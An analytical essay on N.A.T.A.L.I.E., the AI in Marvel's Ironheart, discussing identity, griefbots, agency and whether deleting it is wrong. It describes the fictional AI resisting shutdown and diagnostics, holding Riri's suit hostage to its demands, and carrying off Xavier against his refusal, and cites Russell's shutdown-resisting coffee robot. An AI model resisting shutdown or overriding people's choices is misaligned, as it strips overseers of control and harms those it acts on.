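# Ironheart and N.A.T.A.L.I.E., an AI built from the memory of a dead friend

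## The comics, the series and the story they tell

Ironheart is the superhero name of Riri Williams, a teenage engineer from Chicago who builds her own powered armour in Marvel's comics and in the Disney+ series *Ironheart* (2025). Her best friend, Natalie Washington, dies in a drive-by shooting that also kills Riri's stepfather, Gary. Riri later sets out to make an artificial intelligence to run the armour and unintentionally creates one that looks, talks and remembers like Natalie. She calls it N.A.T.A.L.I.E., and the initials officially stand for "Neuro Autonomous Technical Assistant and Laboratory Intelligence Entity". The story raises the questions of whether such a copy is Natalie in any sense that matters, whether the AI is a person whom Riri can wrong or a piece of her equipment, and whether its company helps her grieve or keeps her from it.

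Similar programs exist outside fiction. A griefbot imitates a particular dead person in conversation and is usually built from data the person left, such as messages and recordings. Digital resurrection is the wider term for any technical re-creation of a dead person's voice, face or conversation. N.A.T.A.L.I.E. is unusual because it is built from Riri's own mind, not from anything Natalie left behind.

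### Riri Williams in print

The writer Brian Michael Bendis and the artist Mike Deodato introduced Riri in *Invincible Iron Man* #7, dated May 2016. Marvel's *How Riri Williams Became the Invincible Ironheart* (2025) outlines her early life. She enters college at 11, loses her stepfather and Natalie to crossfire at a picnic, and at 15 builds a bulky grey suit from scavenged parts by reverse-engineering an old Iron Man design. Tony Stark, the inventor who is Iron Man, hears of her and takes her on as a protégée. When a war between superheroes puts him out of action, he leaves her an AI modelled on his own personality.

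The Stark AI was Riri's mentor for the next two years of stories. It was also the operating system of her armour, according to *IRONHEART (Riri Williams) Bio*, a character biography published by the city government of Chicago, her home town. After a conversation about Natalie, the AI suggested the name "Ironheart". The biography connects the name both with the deaths of Natalie and Riri's stepfather, who were shot in the heart, and with the armour Riri had put around herself since, "both literally and figuratively". Riri had therefore been living with a digital copy of Stark for some time before she made one of Natalie.

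Bendis left Marvel in 2017. Cindy N. Reed, a scholar of African American literature, writes in *Eve Ewing, Ironheart, and Black Women's Fiction* (AAIHS) that fans petitioned for a Black woman to write the character, and that Marvel hired Eve L. Ewing a year later with the support of other creators, including the writer Ta-Nehisi Coates. Ewing is a poet and sociologist from Chicago. Her *Ironheart* #1, drawn by Kevin Libranda and Luciano Vecchio, went on sale on 28 November 2018 (Major Spoilers, 2018), and the series ran for twelve issues.

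Ewing wanted to write about what Riri had been avoiding. In an interview with Childs (2018), in *Spoiler Session*, she described a girl who keeps so busy that she never confronts her "difficult memories and unresolved questions", and who has always found friendship hard. The first issue introduces two remedies for Riri's loneliness within a few pages. Xavier King, a boy from her old street, calls her at the laboratory because her mother asked him to, and after an awkward start they talk late into the night. Natalie's figure appears on the last page. Vecchio told Childs that the page shocked him when he read the script, and that "it made everything click".

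Earlier scenes set up the ending, though this is easy to miss. Baumgartner and DeLaney (2018) didn't discuss the twist in *Ironheart 1*, their review of the issue for the site Retcon Punch, but a reader did in the comments. The reader noted that Riri mentions in passing that she is running an analytics program to find her perfect complement, so the program that produces Natalie's likeness has done roughly what Riri asked of it. The reader also noticed that the scene in which Riri turns down her colleagues' invitation to lunch repeats the staging of Natalie's first meeting with her in Bendis's comic.

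Marvel's catalogue of its artificial characters (2025) places N.A.T.A.L.I.E.'s first appearance in *Ironheart* #1. Dating it to #2, which came out on 16 January 2019, is understandable because Riri has to work out how to deal with the AI in that issue. AIPT's *Ironheart #2 Review* (2019) found the issue overcrowded but enjoyed the exchanges between Riri and N.A.T.A.L.I.E., which it described as an AI "that knows her better than she does".

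In Ewing's comics, people also help Riri with her grief. Reed highlights a scene in which Riri's mother, Ronnie, tells her she cannot keep running away from things and invites her to a grief support group. Reed also counts N.A.T.A.L.I.E. among the Black girls whose friendship sustains Riri, along with the Wakandan princess Shuri and Daija Hamilton, a living school friend whom Riri rescues from kidnappers.

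After Ewing's series ended, Vita Ayala and Danny Lore continued the AI's story in *2020 Ironheart*, a two-part comic that tied into two larger Marvel plots, a law banning superheroes under 21 and a worldwide rebellion of artificial intelligences. Riri obeys the law and puts the armour away. When somebody hacks a fleet of self-driving cars, she and N.A.T.A.L.I.E. trace the attack to André Sims, an employee of Stark's company, and argue about what to do about him. Graphic Policy's *2020 Ironheart #1* (2020) compared the first issue to a stage play, since most of it is this one argument, with Riri cold and logical and the AI "full of emotion". N.A.T.A.L.I.E. then takes the armour and goes after Sims alone, but Riri catches up and they make peace.

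Marvel's accounts differ on why the AI did it. The catalogue calls the episode a rebellion, whereas the biography on the City of Chicago's site, which draws on Marvel's character pages, attributes it to a glitch picked up from Sims's software. Whether the AI malfunctioned or made a decision greatly affects how far it can be blamed, but the comic did not explore this in much depth. Tabu, in *2020 Ironheart #2 Review*, liked the characters but found the treatment of the rights of possibly sentient machines "very cursory" and the runaway suit an old idea. Marvel's catalogue supports the second complaint. J.A.R.V.I.S., an AI that Stark named after his butler, once seized the armour of Stark's associate Pepper Potts and tried to kidnap her, and Friday, another of Stark's assistants, took over several Iron Man suits.

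N.A.T.A.L.I.E. was still active in the comics when the television series came out. In Marvel's history of the character, published nine days before the premiere, the AI and Riri stop Lucia von Bardas, a cyborg who had infected Iron Man's systems with a mystical virus, and save Chicago from her. That story is from the *Iron Man* comics of 2024 and 2025. Comic Book Roundup's *Iron Man #5* (2025) lists the Chicago issue, with Ironheart as guest, under 26 February 2025. Marvel's history includes nothing like the erasure that ends the AI's part in the television series.

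### From page to screen

Marvel Studios announced the series in December 2020 and hired Chinaka Hodge as head writer in April 2021. Ewing joined as a consulting producer. Dominique Thorne plays Riri, and Lyric Ross, whom the studio cast in February 2022, plays both Natalie and N.A.T.A.L.I.E. The crew began filming in Atlanta by early June 2022, moved to Chicago in late October and finished the main shoot by early November, a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The studio had planned to release the series in late 2023, but Disney was cutting back its output and that year's Hollywood strikes delayed the remaining work. Disney+ released three episodes on 24 June 2025 and three more on 1 July. Talking to a chatbot had become ordinary by then, though most viewers had never done it when Hodge and her writers imagined a talking copy of a dead friend.

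In the comics, Riri's first guide is a copy of Tony Stark. The Stark of the films died in *Avengers: Endgame* (2019), and Riri first appeared in *Black Panther: Wakanda Forever* (2022), so the two had never met and he had no reason to leave her a copy of himself. The films had also already made Stark a mentor to Spider-Man, as Scott points out in *The Brilliant Way Ironheart Overcame Its Tony Stark Problem*. (A cartoon, *Marvel's Spider-Man*, did give Riri a Stark-based assistant, which she calls "Not Tony".) The series put N.A.T.A.L.I.E. in Stark's place, which changed the story. The Stark AI could teach Riri how to be a hero, but N.A.T.A.L.I.E. has the manner of a friend who knew her before there was any armour. Riri cannot switch on her most useful piece of equipment without seeing the friend she lost.

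Hodge's team also changed Xavier from a neighbour in the comics to Natalie's brother, Xavier Washington, in the series. This matters for N.A.T.A.L.I.E. because the AI now meets someone else who has a claim to Natalie's memory.

### The plot of the six episodes

Riri loses her place at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for selling her work to other students, and takes her new armour home to Chicago. She is still grieving for Natalie and Gary, who were killed in a drive-by shooting (some fan sites wrongly call it a school shooting). She needs money for the suit, so she joins a gang of thieves led by Parker Robbins, known as the Hood, whose cloak gives him magical powers. She also maps her own brain to create an AI for the armour, and the result is N.A.T.A.L.I.E.

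Riri is not sure she wants to keep the AI, but she loses control of the decision. Ronnie discovers it. During a robbery N.A.T.A.L.I.E. reconnects to the suit and nearly ruins the job, then freezes when a guard draws a gun. Afterwards it warns Riri about Parker's powers. In the third episode, a robbery at an agricultural technology company goes wrong and the building fills with carbon dioxide. Parker's cousin John attacks Riri. N.A.T.A.L.I.E. gets her out, and John suffocates.

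Parker learns of Riri's part in the death and sends the gang to kill her. When Riri has a panic attack, N.A.T.A.L.I.E. fetches Xavier, who is horrified and demands that Riri delete the AI. Hurt, N.A.T.A.L.I.E. leaves with the armour. Slug, the gang's hacker, captures the AI and the armour, and N.A.T.A.L.I.E. breaks free, still angry with Riri. Then Zeke Stane, an arms dealer Riri had blackmailed for parts, returns with bionic implants and tears her suit to pieces.

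Riri makes up with her mother, with Xavier and with N.A.T.A.L.I.E., and they help her build a new suit in Gary's garage out of the car she and Gary had been restoring. Her friend Zelma Stanton, who practises magic, uses a spell to power the suit, and the spell also deletes N.A.T.A.L.I.E.

Riri tries to make the AI again and cannot. Against everyone's advice, she goes to Parker's hideout, fools him with a hologram and takes the cloak. Downstairs she meets Mephisto, the demon who gave Parker the cloak, and he offers her a bargain too. She accepts on condition that he leaves her loved ones alone. Natalie then appears, apparently alive. As Riri hugs her, dark veins spread along Riri's arm, like those the cloak gave Parker.

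### Reception and the open ending

Reviews were mildly favourable. Rotten Tomatoes counted 76 per cent of 131 reviews as positive, and Metacritic's weighted average was 57 out of 100. Shunyata (2025), in an otherwise unfavourable review for RogerEbert.com, called Thorne "a shining light". Users flooded Rotten Tomatoes and IMDb with negative ratings before the first episodes were released, so the audience scores are a poor guide to what viewers thought. Marvel productions with women or people of colour in the lead often receive such ratings, a practice known as review bombing.

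The bargain with Mephisto was meant to leave room for more of the story. The producers had first considered Dormammu, the demon behind the cloak in the comics, but chose Mephisto because he suited a story about ambition and what people will give up for what they want. Hodge had presented both leads in those terms in publicity material from The Walt Disney Company, describing Riri and Parker as people who "come from nothing" and keep hearing that their turn has not come. In May 2025, Marvel was waiting to see how the series did before deciding on a second season, and by late 2026 it had announced no continuation. Nothing on screen has yet established whether the young woman Riri embraces in the last scene is really Natalie.

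## Is N.A.T.A.L.I.E. the same person as Natalie?

Riri was trying to build an assistant and didn't intend to copy her friend. Whether the AI could still be Natalie depends a good deal on where its contents came from.

### How Riri makes the AI

Laughing Place's *Recap* of the first episode describes how the AI first appears in the series. Riri is working on the suit and listening to a mixtape from Xavier when she hears an old voicemail from Natalie, which brings back the night of the shooting. She argues with her mother, goes back to work, connects her computer to her own head and starts the program. The power seems to fail, and a timer shows four hours until the AI is ready. Riri watches the countdown, thinks of Natalie and falls asleep. In the morning somebody calls her name. She looks up, sees a projection of Natalie and faints.

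The computer was therefore reading Riri's brain on a night when Natalie's voice had just upset her. In Inverse's *Ironheart Star Dominique Thorne Teases Marvel's "Insane" New Phase*, Thorne describes the scan as going "straight to the subconscious and the heart" to pull out something Riri needed to face. Riri doesn't understand how it happened. Robots Over Dinosaurs' *Ironheart promotes AI besties and I think it's kinda dangerous* describes a scene in which Ronnie asks for a similar copy of Gary, and Riri replies that she doesn't know how to make one but would if she could.

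Accounts of the comics differ on how the AI came to resemble Natalie. According to Marvel, it scanned Riri's mind while she slept and used her memories to mimic Natalie. Wilson's *10 Things You Didn't Know About Ironheart* says that Riri left the program unfinished to fight a villain called Clash and came back to find that it had completed itself from her brainwaves. In both accounts, the likeness came from Riri. The AI appears as a teenager, which Soap Central's *Who is Ironheart's N.A.T.A.L.I.E.?* calls an "aged-up form" of Natalie, but Natalie died as a child, so nobody had ever known her at that age.

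### Three sources for a copy

The Tony Stark AI of the earlier comics was copied from Stark's own mind, a much better source, so it could in principle contain things he had never told anyone. It became active when he fell into a coma, and after he recovered he briefly used it in his armour. Stark and the copy therefore existed at the same time for a while, which is a separate problem for anyone who wants to call the copy Stark.

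In "Be Right Back", a 2013 episode of the British anthology series *Black Mirror*, Martha's partner Ash dies, and a friend signs her up, against her wishes, for a service that imitates him using his online posts and messages. Martha later gives in and uses it, first by text, then by telephone and finally in a synthetic body. Before his death, Ash posts a childhood photograph of himself online as a joke, but tells Martha the sad family history behind it. The copy later calls the photograph funny because it has Ash's caption but no record of that conversation.

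N.A.T.A.L.I.E. would probably have got that photograph right, because it was built from the memory of Riri, the friend who heard the story. Riri's memory includes private conversations, Natalie's tone of voice and what made her laugh, but it leaves out most of Natalie's life, since Riri was not there for it. Creative Collaboration's *'Ironheart' review* (2025) makes the comparison with "Be Right Back" and suggests that in Marvel's world an AI can simply be perfect, with all of Natalie's mannerisms and memories. But even a perfect reading of Riri's brain would capture only what Riri remembers of Natalie. In the third episode, the AI admits to gaps in its memories.

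### How a real griefbot works

Real griefbots resemble Ash's copy more than Natalie's, because nobody can yet read memories out of a brain. The builders collect what the dead person left, such as text messages, emails and voice notes. The replies come from a large language model, a program trained on a vast body of text to predict which words come next. To make it sound like the dead person, the builders can train it further on that person's messages, or put a description of the person and samples of their writing into the instructions it receives before each conversation. Many systems also keep the messages in a searchable store. When a user mentions a holiday, the software finds messages about it and passes them to the model along with what the user wrote.

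Speech needs separate voice-cloning software, which analyses recordings for pitch, accent and rhythm, then reads the model's replies aloud in a similar voice. The software doesn't choose the words, so a convincing voice can deliver a wrong answer.

Wrong answers are hard to avoid. If a widow asks what her husband thought of their first flat, and no surviving message mentions it, the model can still produce a fluent answer about the damp and the lovely light, because it was trained on how people in general talk about first flats. Builders can instruct it to answer "I don't know" in such cases, but this doesn't always work, and a bot that kept giving that answer would imitate him poorly.

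Eugenia Kuyda, co-founder of the chatbot company Luka, ran into the shortage of data early, when she built a chatbot of her close friend Roman Mazurenko. He had died in Moscow in November 2015 after a car hit him. Casey Newton told the story in *Speak, Memory* (The Verge, 2016). Kuyda had thousands of messages from Mazurenko, and his friends and parents contributed more, for a total of over 8,000 lines of text. Her engineers used these with a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, that they had already trained on Russian. They tuned it to favour Mazurenko's own words whenever a suitable line existed, but only a small percentage of its replies were really his, and the network generated the rest. Mazurenko's father told Newton that the program sometimes answered incorrectly.

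Newer systems need less material. In November 2025 the company 2wai advertised an app that makes a talking video avatar of a person from about three minutes of phone footage. The advertisement shows a dead woman's avatar chatting with her pregnant daughter and then with her grandson as he grows up. Three minutes of footage may be enough to copy a face and a voice, but it can't contain a grandmother's opinions about a boy she never met, so the software has to invent them. The teenage Natalie in the comics is invented in much the same way, since Riri's memories of her friend stop at the shooting.

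### The argument against identity

The case against calling the AI Natalie is that it would have to be psychologically continuous with her, meaning that its memories, intentions and character would have to carry on from hers, but everything in it came from Riri's brain. This argument relies on the unstated assumption that nothing that reached the AI through Riri could count as a continuation of Natalie, and most of the disagreement is about that assumption.

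The British philosopher Derek Parfit set out the best-known account of psychological continuity in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He began with direct connections, such as remembering yesterday's lunch or carrying out a plan made last week. A person today is strongly connected to someone yesterday if they have at least half as many of these connections as nearly every actual person has from one day to the next. Continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong connections. An old woman may remember nothing of being six, but she is still continuous with the six-year-old because each day in between was strongly connected to the next.

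The view Parfit examined adds two conditions for identity. The continuity must have the right kind of cause, and it must not branch, so only one later person may be continuous with the earlier one in this way. The Stark AI may well be continuous with Stark, but it fails the branching condition once Stark wakes up. Parfit didn't think this should trouble anyone much. He thought continuity is what matters in survival, whatever its cause, so a person facing death could reasonably care about having such a copy almost as much as about living on.

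Animalists, such as the philosopher Eric Olson, deny that identity depends on psychology. They hold that each of us is a living human organism, so on their view no hologram could be Natalie, however good its memory. Parfit's account is therefore about as lenient a test as there is for N.A.T.A.L.I.E., and the AI still does badly on it.

Parfit imagined a woman, Jane, whose brain receives copies of Paul's memory traces, so that she seems to remember Venice as he saw it. He called such states quasi-memories. N.A.T.A.L.I.E. may have quasi-memories too, but they are Riri's, not Natalie's. Riri's brain holds a memory of seeing Natalie die but no record of what Natalie saw. Measured by direct connections, the AI is closer to Riri than to Natalie. In Soap Central's *Here's what makes Ironheart's N.A.T.A.L.I.E. special*, Lyric Ross, who plays the AI, also likens it to Riri. She says that it took on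 challenges much as Riri did, and that the two were "kind of one in the same, but at the same time, very different".

Not quite everything in the AI came from Riri's brain. Riri wrote the scanning software, and the AI goes on to have experiences of its own. Laughing Place's *Recap* of the fifth episode opens with it alone in the suit, watching old videos of Riri and the living Natalie. Those videos are a second source, of the kind a griefbot has. But they don't show that the AI is Natalie, because it already had her personality by then, and watching a recording of someone's life is different from remembering it.

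A better reply is that Natalie helped cause Riri's memories. Natalie made a joke, Riri remembered it, and the scan passed it on. If any cause will do, as Parfit thought, it shouldn't matter that the route ran through a friend. This reply does show that something of Natalie reached the AI. Her jokes, her stubbornness and her way of calming Riri may have come through more or less intact. But character is only part of continuity, and the AI received only what Natalie showed Riri, as Riri understood it. If Xavier had scanned his own brain, he would have produced a different Natalie, a sister who was perhaps bossier and knew different songs. The same causal argument would apply to both copies, and neither would have Natalie's own view of her life.

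Other people may also help make someone who they are. In *Holding and Letting Go* (2014), the American philosopher Hilde Lindemann argues that we hold one another in our identities through the stories we tell and the way we treat each other. A family does this for a grandfather with dementia when they play his favourite records and tell the nurses what he did for a living. Riri does something similar when she laughs with the AI over old times, and so does Ronnie when she marvels at how well it captures Natalie's spirit.

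In Laughing Place's *Recap* of the fourth episode, Xavier wants the AI deleted because he doesn't accept that it is his sister. If identity depended on recognition alone, the AI would be Natalie in Ronnie's kitchen and stop being Natalie when Xavier arrived, which can't be right. Lindemann's idea works best where there is already somebody to hold. The grandfather is the man who liked those records, whatever he has forgotten, but whether N.A.T.A.L.I.E. is Natalie is the point in dispute. Xavier becomes more accepting in the fifth episode, but he can work alongside the AI without believing that it is his sister.

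### A secret Riri never heard

Suppose that a month before she died, Natalie told Xavier she had applied to a school in another city and made him promise not to tell Riri. Xavier now asks N.A.T.A.L.I.E. what they talked about that night. It might admit that it doesn't know, or invent something, as a griefbot would. It might even guess correctly, because Riri had once seen a prospectus in Natalie's bag. A correct guess still wouldn't be a memory of the conversation, because it would come from Riri's having seen the prospectus. And if Xavier told the AI the secret, it would know it the same way Riri would if he told her.

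In Laughing Place's *Recap* of the third episode, N.A.T.A.L.I.E. admits that it has gaps in its memory but points out that it would have them if it were really alive, too. That is fair, and one forgotten evening would prove nothing, but the pattern of gaps would be more telling. A living Natalie would have forgotten some afternoons with Riri but remembered some evenings at home with her brother, while an AI made from Riri's memory would have nothing from those evenings unless Riri had been there or had heard about them.

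The likeliest case of the AI knowing something that Riri could not comes in the third episode. Riri has a panic attack in Gary's garage, N.A.T.A.L.I.E. calms her, and Riri asks how it did that, because only the real Natalie ever could. Natalie had calmed Riri before, so Riri's brain held a record of the method, even if she couldn't have described it. The scan can therefore explain what N.A.T.A.L.I.E. did, though the scene invites viewers to wonder whether more of Natalie has survived.

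The happy memory of Gary in the fifth episode is less clear. The AI projects a scene of a young Riri dancing with him in the garage, where he calls her "Ironhead". *The MCU Just Revived A Forgotten Part Of Iron Man's Legacy* suggests that the brain scan could have recorded the memory, and that the projection may use a technology Stark once demonstrated for replaying his own past. Riri is visible in the scene, but this is weak evidence that it shows what Natalie saw, because people often picture their own past from the outside and the AI had been watching old videos earlier in the episode. If the memory came from the scan, it counts somewhat against identity, because the AI would then hold parts of Riri's life that need not have involved Natalie.

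The AI also suggests calling Shuri, whom Riri met only after Natalie died, so it could have learned about her from the scan or from talking to Riri, but not from Natalie. Laughing Place's accounts of the episodes include no clear case in which the AI knows a fact about Natalie that Riri couldn't have known. The comics' teenage Natalie isn't such a case either. Natalie never lived those extra years, so they don't show hidden knowledge of who she would have become.

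### Natalie's return

The finale raises the same question about a different Natalie. Riri goes after Parker's cloak, hoping it can restore the AI. According to Gizmodo's *Let's Talk About the Ending of 'Ironheart'*, Mephisto offers to bring back a Natalie without saying which one. When a figure walks into the garage, Riri takes it for the AI and tells it to "run diagnostic". The figure reacts as a human friend would, and Riri embraces her.

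Gizmodo concludes that this is the real Natalie, and Scott likewise writes that Natalie returns in the flesh, not as the program. Marvel's *'Ironheart' Showrunner Chinaka Hodge Breaks Down the Finale and that Devilish Reveal* (2025) describes the bargain the same way, but Hodge's own remarks are about its consequences. She points to the scar on Riri's arm, which she thinks "says everything". In Gizmodo's *Dominique Thorne Breaks Down That Shocking 'Ironheart' Cliffhanger*, she says the ending sets Riri up to make "big, grown woman decisions". Neither comment explains how Mephisto brought Natalie back.

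That matters because a body proves less than it seems to. It shows that the young woman is not the old hologram. But a demon who can make a living body might have filled its head from Riri's memories, and then Riri would be hugging a second N.A.T.A.L.I.E. made of flesh. Xavier could find out more with one question about the school in another city than Riri could with any number of hugs. (Marvel's world may also contain souls, in which case the answer could depend on something no question would reveal.)

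If she really is Natalie, the AI has not come back with her. Natalie was dead during the robberies, when John was left to suffocate, and when the last suit was built, so she would not remember any of it or know that an AI with her face had existed. Ross treats them as separate parts. She told Scott that both have "a great deal of personality" but it looks different in each, and described the human Natalie as "cooler" and more "relaxed". Ross expects to miss playing the AI if the story continues with Natalie, and feels she didn't have enough time to explore it.

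Thorne sees the bargain as Riri's chance to shed the one burden she had never managed to shed on her own. That burden is much older than the AI. Riri went looking for N.A.T.A.L.I.E. but accepted Natalie, and the series ends before she has to explain to anyone, including Natalie, what happened to the AI.

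## Is N.A.T.A.L.I.E. a person or a tool?

N.A.T.A.L.I.E. could be a person without being Natalie. In the third episode, it asks Riri to treat it as a friend and partner, and Riri objects that it is an AI. Their disagreement involves more than one question, because people use the word "person" both for what a being can do and for what others owe it.

### Tools, agents and moral patients

A tool serves its user's purposes and has no aims of its own. This is true even of a complicated tool that can surprise its owner, such as a satnav that directs a driver down a farm track.

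An agent acts on its own aims. Those aims may have come from somebody else, as many people's come from their parents, so their source isn't a good test of agency. A more useful test is whether something can refuse, bargain or find a way around an order that conflicts with its aims, since a tool can only obey or break down.

A moral patient is a being that can itself be wronged, whatever its use to others. Kicking a dog wrongs the dog, even if its owner doesn't mind, whereas slashing a car's tyres wrongs only the car's owner.

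It is possible to be an agent without being a moral patient. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that a company can be an agent, since it forms judgements and pursues goals over many years. But hardly anyone thinks that winding up a company hurts the company, as opposed to its staff and shareholders. An AI might be like this. It might even resist being switched off without minding it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example, in *Human Compatible* (2019), of a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. It has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, because it can't fetch coffee when it is off. (A newborn baby is the opposite case, a moral patient that can do very little.)

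### What N.A.T.A.L.I.E. does

N.A.T.A.L.I.E. is disobedient almost from the start. According to The Cinemaholic's *Ironheart Episode 1, 2 and 3 Recap*, it names itself, and Riri tries desperately to shut it down. Soap Central's *Ironheart Episodes 1-3 recap and ending explained* says it also resists diagnostics that could delete it. Russell's robot would do the same, so this is evidence that N.A.T.A.L.I.E. has an aim, but not yet that it feels fear.

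Riri then locks the AI to her laptop and goes out to buy parts. Ronnie, who paints, is using a projector when the AI escapes into it, and it calms her down when she gets frightened. During the robbery of TNNL, a company building private roads under Chicago, the AI appears in the suit's display without warning. Riri loses control and drops the drive containing the virus she was supposed to install, so she and the AI have to improvise another way to stop the company's vehicles.

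An ordinary software fault could make an assistant connect at the wrong moment. The warning about Parker is better evidence of agency, because Riri hasn't asked for advice and needs Parker's money. N.A.T.A.L.I.E. repeats the warning in the next episode. The entertainment site mxdwn describes the AI as Riri's voice of reason throughout the series.

When a guard points a gun at them, N.A.T.A.L.I.E. stops responding, and Parker shoots the guard in the shoulder. The AI later explains that it remembers parts of the night Natalie died and that the memory made it flee. Riri thinks an AI shouldn't react to a memory like this. As an engineer she has a point, since armour that fails at the sight of a gun endangers its wearer. But the memory came from her, and the reaction closely resembles her own panic attacks. The freeze is little evidence for or against agency, because it served nobody's aims. It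 is more interesting as a possible sign of fear, if the scan could copy fear along with the memory.

In the third episode, Riri wants the AI to upgrade the suit, but it refuses. According to The Cinemaholic, it is tired of being treated like a genie and would rather spend the day with her. Laughing Place adds that it has taken control of the suit and won't give it back until Riri agrees. This is hard to describe as the behaviour of a tool, and the demand is a strange one for an assistant to make because a day out with Riri would not improve the suit.

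In the fourth episode, N.A.T.A.L.I.E. has kind motives but wrongs Xavier. When Riri has a panic attack in mid-air, the AI lands, lets her out and flies to Xavier's window, where the empty suit opens and gestures for him to climb in. He refuses, and it carries him off anyway. If N.A.T.A.L.I.E. deserves credit for its rescues, it also deserves some blame for taking Xavier after he said no. Xavier soon demands that Riri delete it, which she appears to consider, and the AI leaves with the suit.

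In the fifth episode, N.A.T.A.L.I.E. is alone on a rooftop, watching old videos of Riri and Natalie, when Slug captures it (Ashley, 2025, *Ironheart Episode 5 Easter Eggs & Breakdown*). Riri isn't in this scene, so N.A.T.A.L.I.E. has nobody to impress. It breaks out of Slug's truck just in time to stop the truck from running Riri over, then goes back to arguing with her about Xavier. After Zeke destroys the suit, Riri salvages a part from the wreck to try to save the AI. It offers to help her fight, and she apologises for what she said.

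The comics are similarly mixed. In *2020 Ironheart* the AI presses Riri to confront André Sims and takes the armour when she won't. Marvel has explained this both as a glitch, which suggests a tool, and as a rebellion, which suggests an agent. Rebellion fits better with how the episode is resolved, because Riri and N.A.T.A.L.I.E. make peace, whereas a glitch would only need to be repaired.

The AI's conduct therefore supports calling it an agent, even though Riri often treats it as equipment. Her treatment of it proves little either way, because she treats people much the same. *'Ironheart' thoughts, Season 1, Episode 4* (2025) compares how she uses the people around her to how she scavenges for parts. The review lists N.A.T.A.L.I.E., Zeke, Xavier and Ronnie among those with reason to resent how she treats them.

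### Who is responsible for John's death?

John dies during the robbery of Heirlum, an agricultural company. Riri has left the suit outside with the AI at the controls because the building detects metal. She wants a piece of Parker's cloak, so she has hidden a laser cutter under a patch of Zeke's synthetic skin. The cutter sets off the alarm, the building locks down and the greenhouses fill with carbon dioxide. N.A.T.A.L.I.E. flies in and rescues some of the crew while pretending to be Riri. Meanwhile, John finds Riri with the piece of cloak and attacks her, and they fight until they can hardly breathe. The suit arrives, takes Riri and leaves him. Parker later asks her to search the building again, and she reports that John is dead.

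Riri gets most of the blame for the death of Parker's cousin. Telltale TV's *Ironheart Season 1 Episodes 4-6 Review* (2025) calls her responsible, and Riri herself panics at the thought that she effectively killed him. Parker blames her too, after a vision of the suit's shadow falling over his suffocating cousin. But N.A.T.A.L.I.E. was flying the suit when it came for Riri.

If the AI is a tool, Riri is responsible for its part in the death. She had made it by accident and didn't understand it, yet she put it in sole charge of a flying suit on a job where people might die. The philosopher Andreas Matthias identified a problem with this kind of judgement in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). When a machine learns for itself, its maker may be unable to predict what it will do, so blaming the maker seems unfair, yet there is no one else to blame. This defence doesn't help Riri much, because she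 had already seen the AI interrupt one robbery, freeze when faced with a gun and hold her suit to ransom.

If N.A.T.A.L.I.E. is an agent, it may share responsibility, but agency alone isn't enough. A fox acts on its own aims, yet people don't hold it morally responsible for killing hens. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in *Responsibility and Control* (1998), hold that a responsible agent must act from a process that responds to reasons. Roughly, it must be able to recognise good reasons for acting differently, including moral ones, and sometimes act on them. N.A.T.A.L.I.E. has spent much of two episodes telling Riri not to work with criminals, so it seems to understand moral reasons quite well.

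It is less clear whether N.A.T.A.L.I.E. did anything wrong. Taking Riri out first is easy to defend, because John had just attacked her, she was suffocating, and the suit is built for one wearer. Not going back for him would be harder to defend if there was time, and that criticism also applies to Riri, who was in the suit by then. In the recaps, neither of them returns until Parker asks.

Sharing responsibility also doesn't necessarily reduce it, since two hikers who abandon a third can each be fully to blame. Finding that N.A.T.A.L.I.E. was partly responsible wouldn't excuse Riri, who would still have set off the alarm.

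### The argument about deletion

Responsibility depends on what N.A.T.A.L.I.E. can do. Deletion raises the question of what Riri and her friends owe it. Erasing a being with interests without good reason wrongs it, and N.A.T.A.L.I.E. has interests. Xavier's demand and the new suit's magical power source therefore raise a moral question about the AI as well as about the people who loved Natalie.

The argument depends almost entirely on the second premise. N.A.T.A.L.I.E. has interests in this sense only if things can go well or badly for it. Having goals, as the coffee robot does, isn't enough. The series gives plenty of apparent evidence that N.A.T.A.L.I.E. has such interests, since the AI wants Riri's company, resents being treated as a servant and is hurt when she seems willing to delete it.

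One objection is that N.A.T.A.L.I.E.'s hurt is a performance. Riri has years of memories of how Natalie sounded when she was upset. A program made from those memories could reproduce the voice, the look and the storming off without feeling anything, much as an actor can cry on cue. Real chatbots raise the same worry because they learn from huge amounts of human writing, much of it about feelings.

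For that reason, researchers who study consciousness in real AI systems put limited weight on what the systems say about themselves. Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues propose an alternative in *Identifying Indicators of Consciousness in AI Systems* (2025). They start with scientific theories of consciousness, work out what each would require of a machine, and check whether a given system has those features. On global workspace theory, for example, information becomes conscious when it enters a shared store of limited capacity and becomes available to many specialised processes at once. An assessor would therefore look for such a store in the system's design. Finding one should raise the assessor's estimate that the system is conscious, by an amount that depends on how plausible the theory is, but it wouldn't prove it. Even if the system were conscious, many philosophers would want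 to know whether any of its experiences feel good or bad to it before deciding whether it has moral status.

Nobody in *Ironheart* examines N.A.T.A.L.I.E. in this way, though Riri has both the code and the skill. Such an examination might favour N.A.T.A.L.I.E. more than it would a chatbot. The Cinemaholic explains that Riri was trying to recreate Griot, Wakanda's AI, and hoped that the link to her brain would let the new program surpass existing models. If the scan copied some of the brain's workings as well as its memories, the AI could have inherited whatever makes being hurt feel like something to Riri. If it copied only the memories, the objection still mostly holds.

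Another reply is that a storyteller can make it true that a character has an inner life without explaining the engineering. Viewers of *Toy Story* don't need to know how a plastic cowboy could be jealous. The rooftop scene comes close to doing this for N.A.T.A.L.I.E., because films usually show a character alone with old videos to convey what that character feels. Lyric Ross plays the part accordingly. She told Scott that the AI receives good and bad memories but concentrates on the love and joy more than the heartbreak. Riri has mostly done the opposite with the same memories. If the AI were only replaying Riri's memories, we would expect it to share more of her gloom.

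The critic at Robots Over Dinosaurs grants that the AI can speak, remember and engage with people, but denies that it is "alive". The series never explicitly settles the question. Still, scenes that show N.A.T.A.L.I.E. alone are about as much evidence of an inner life as television can offer, and on balance the story seems meant to make viewers believe that N.A.T.A.L.I.E. can be hurt. The portrayal of one fictional AI is no reason to believe a real chatbot that complains of being lonely.

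If N.A.T.A.L.I.E. does have interests, Xavier might still have a good reason for his demand, but deletion is a drastic way to meet it. He objects that the AI has his sister's face and manner but is not his sister. Riri could have asked it to change its appearance or stay away from him, and either would have harmed it much less than deletion. She never considers these options, because N.A.T.A.L.I.E. has already flown off.

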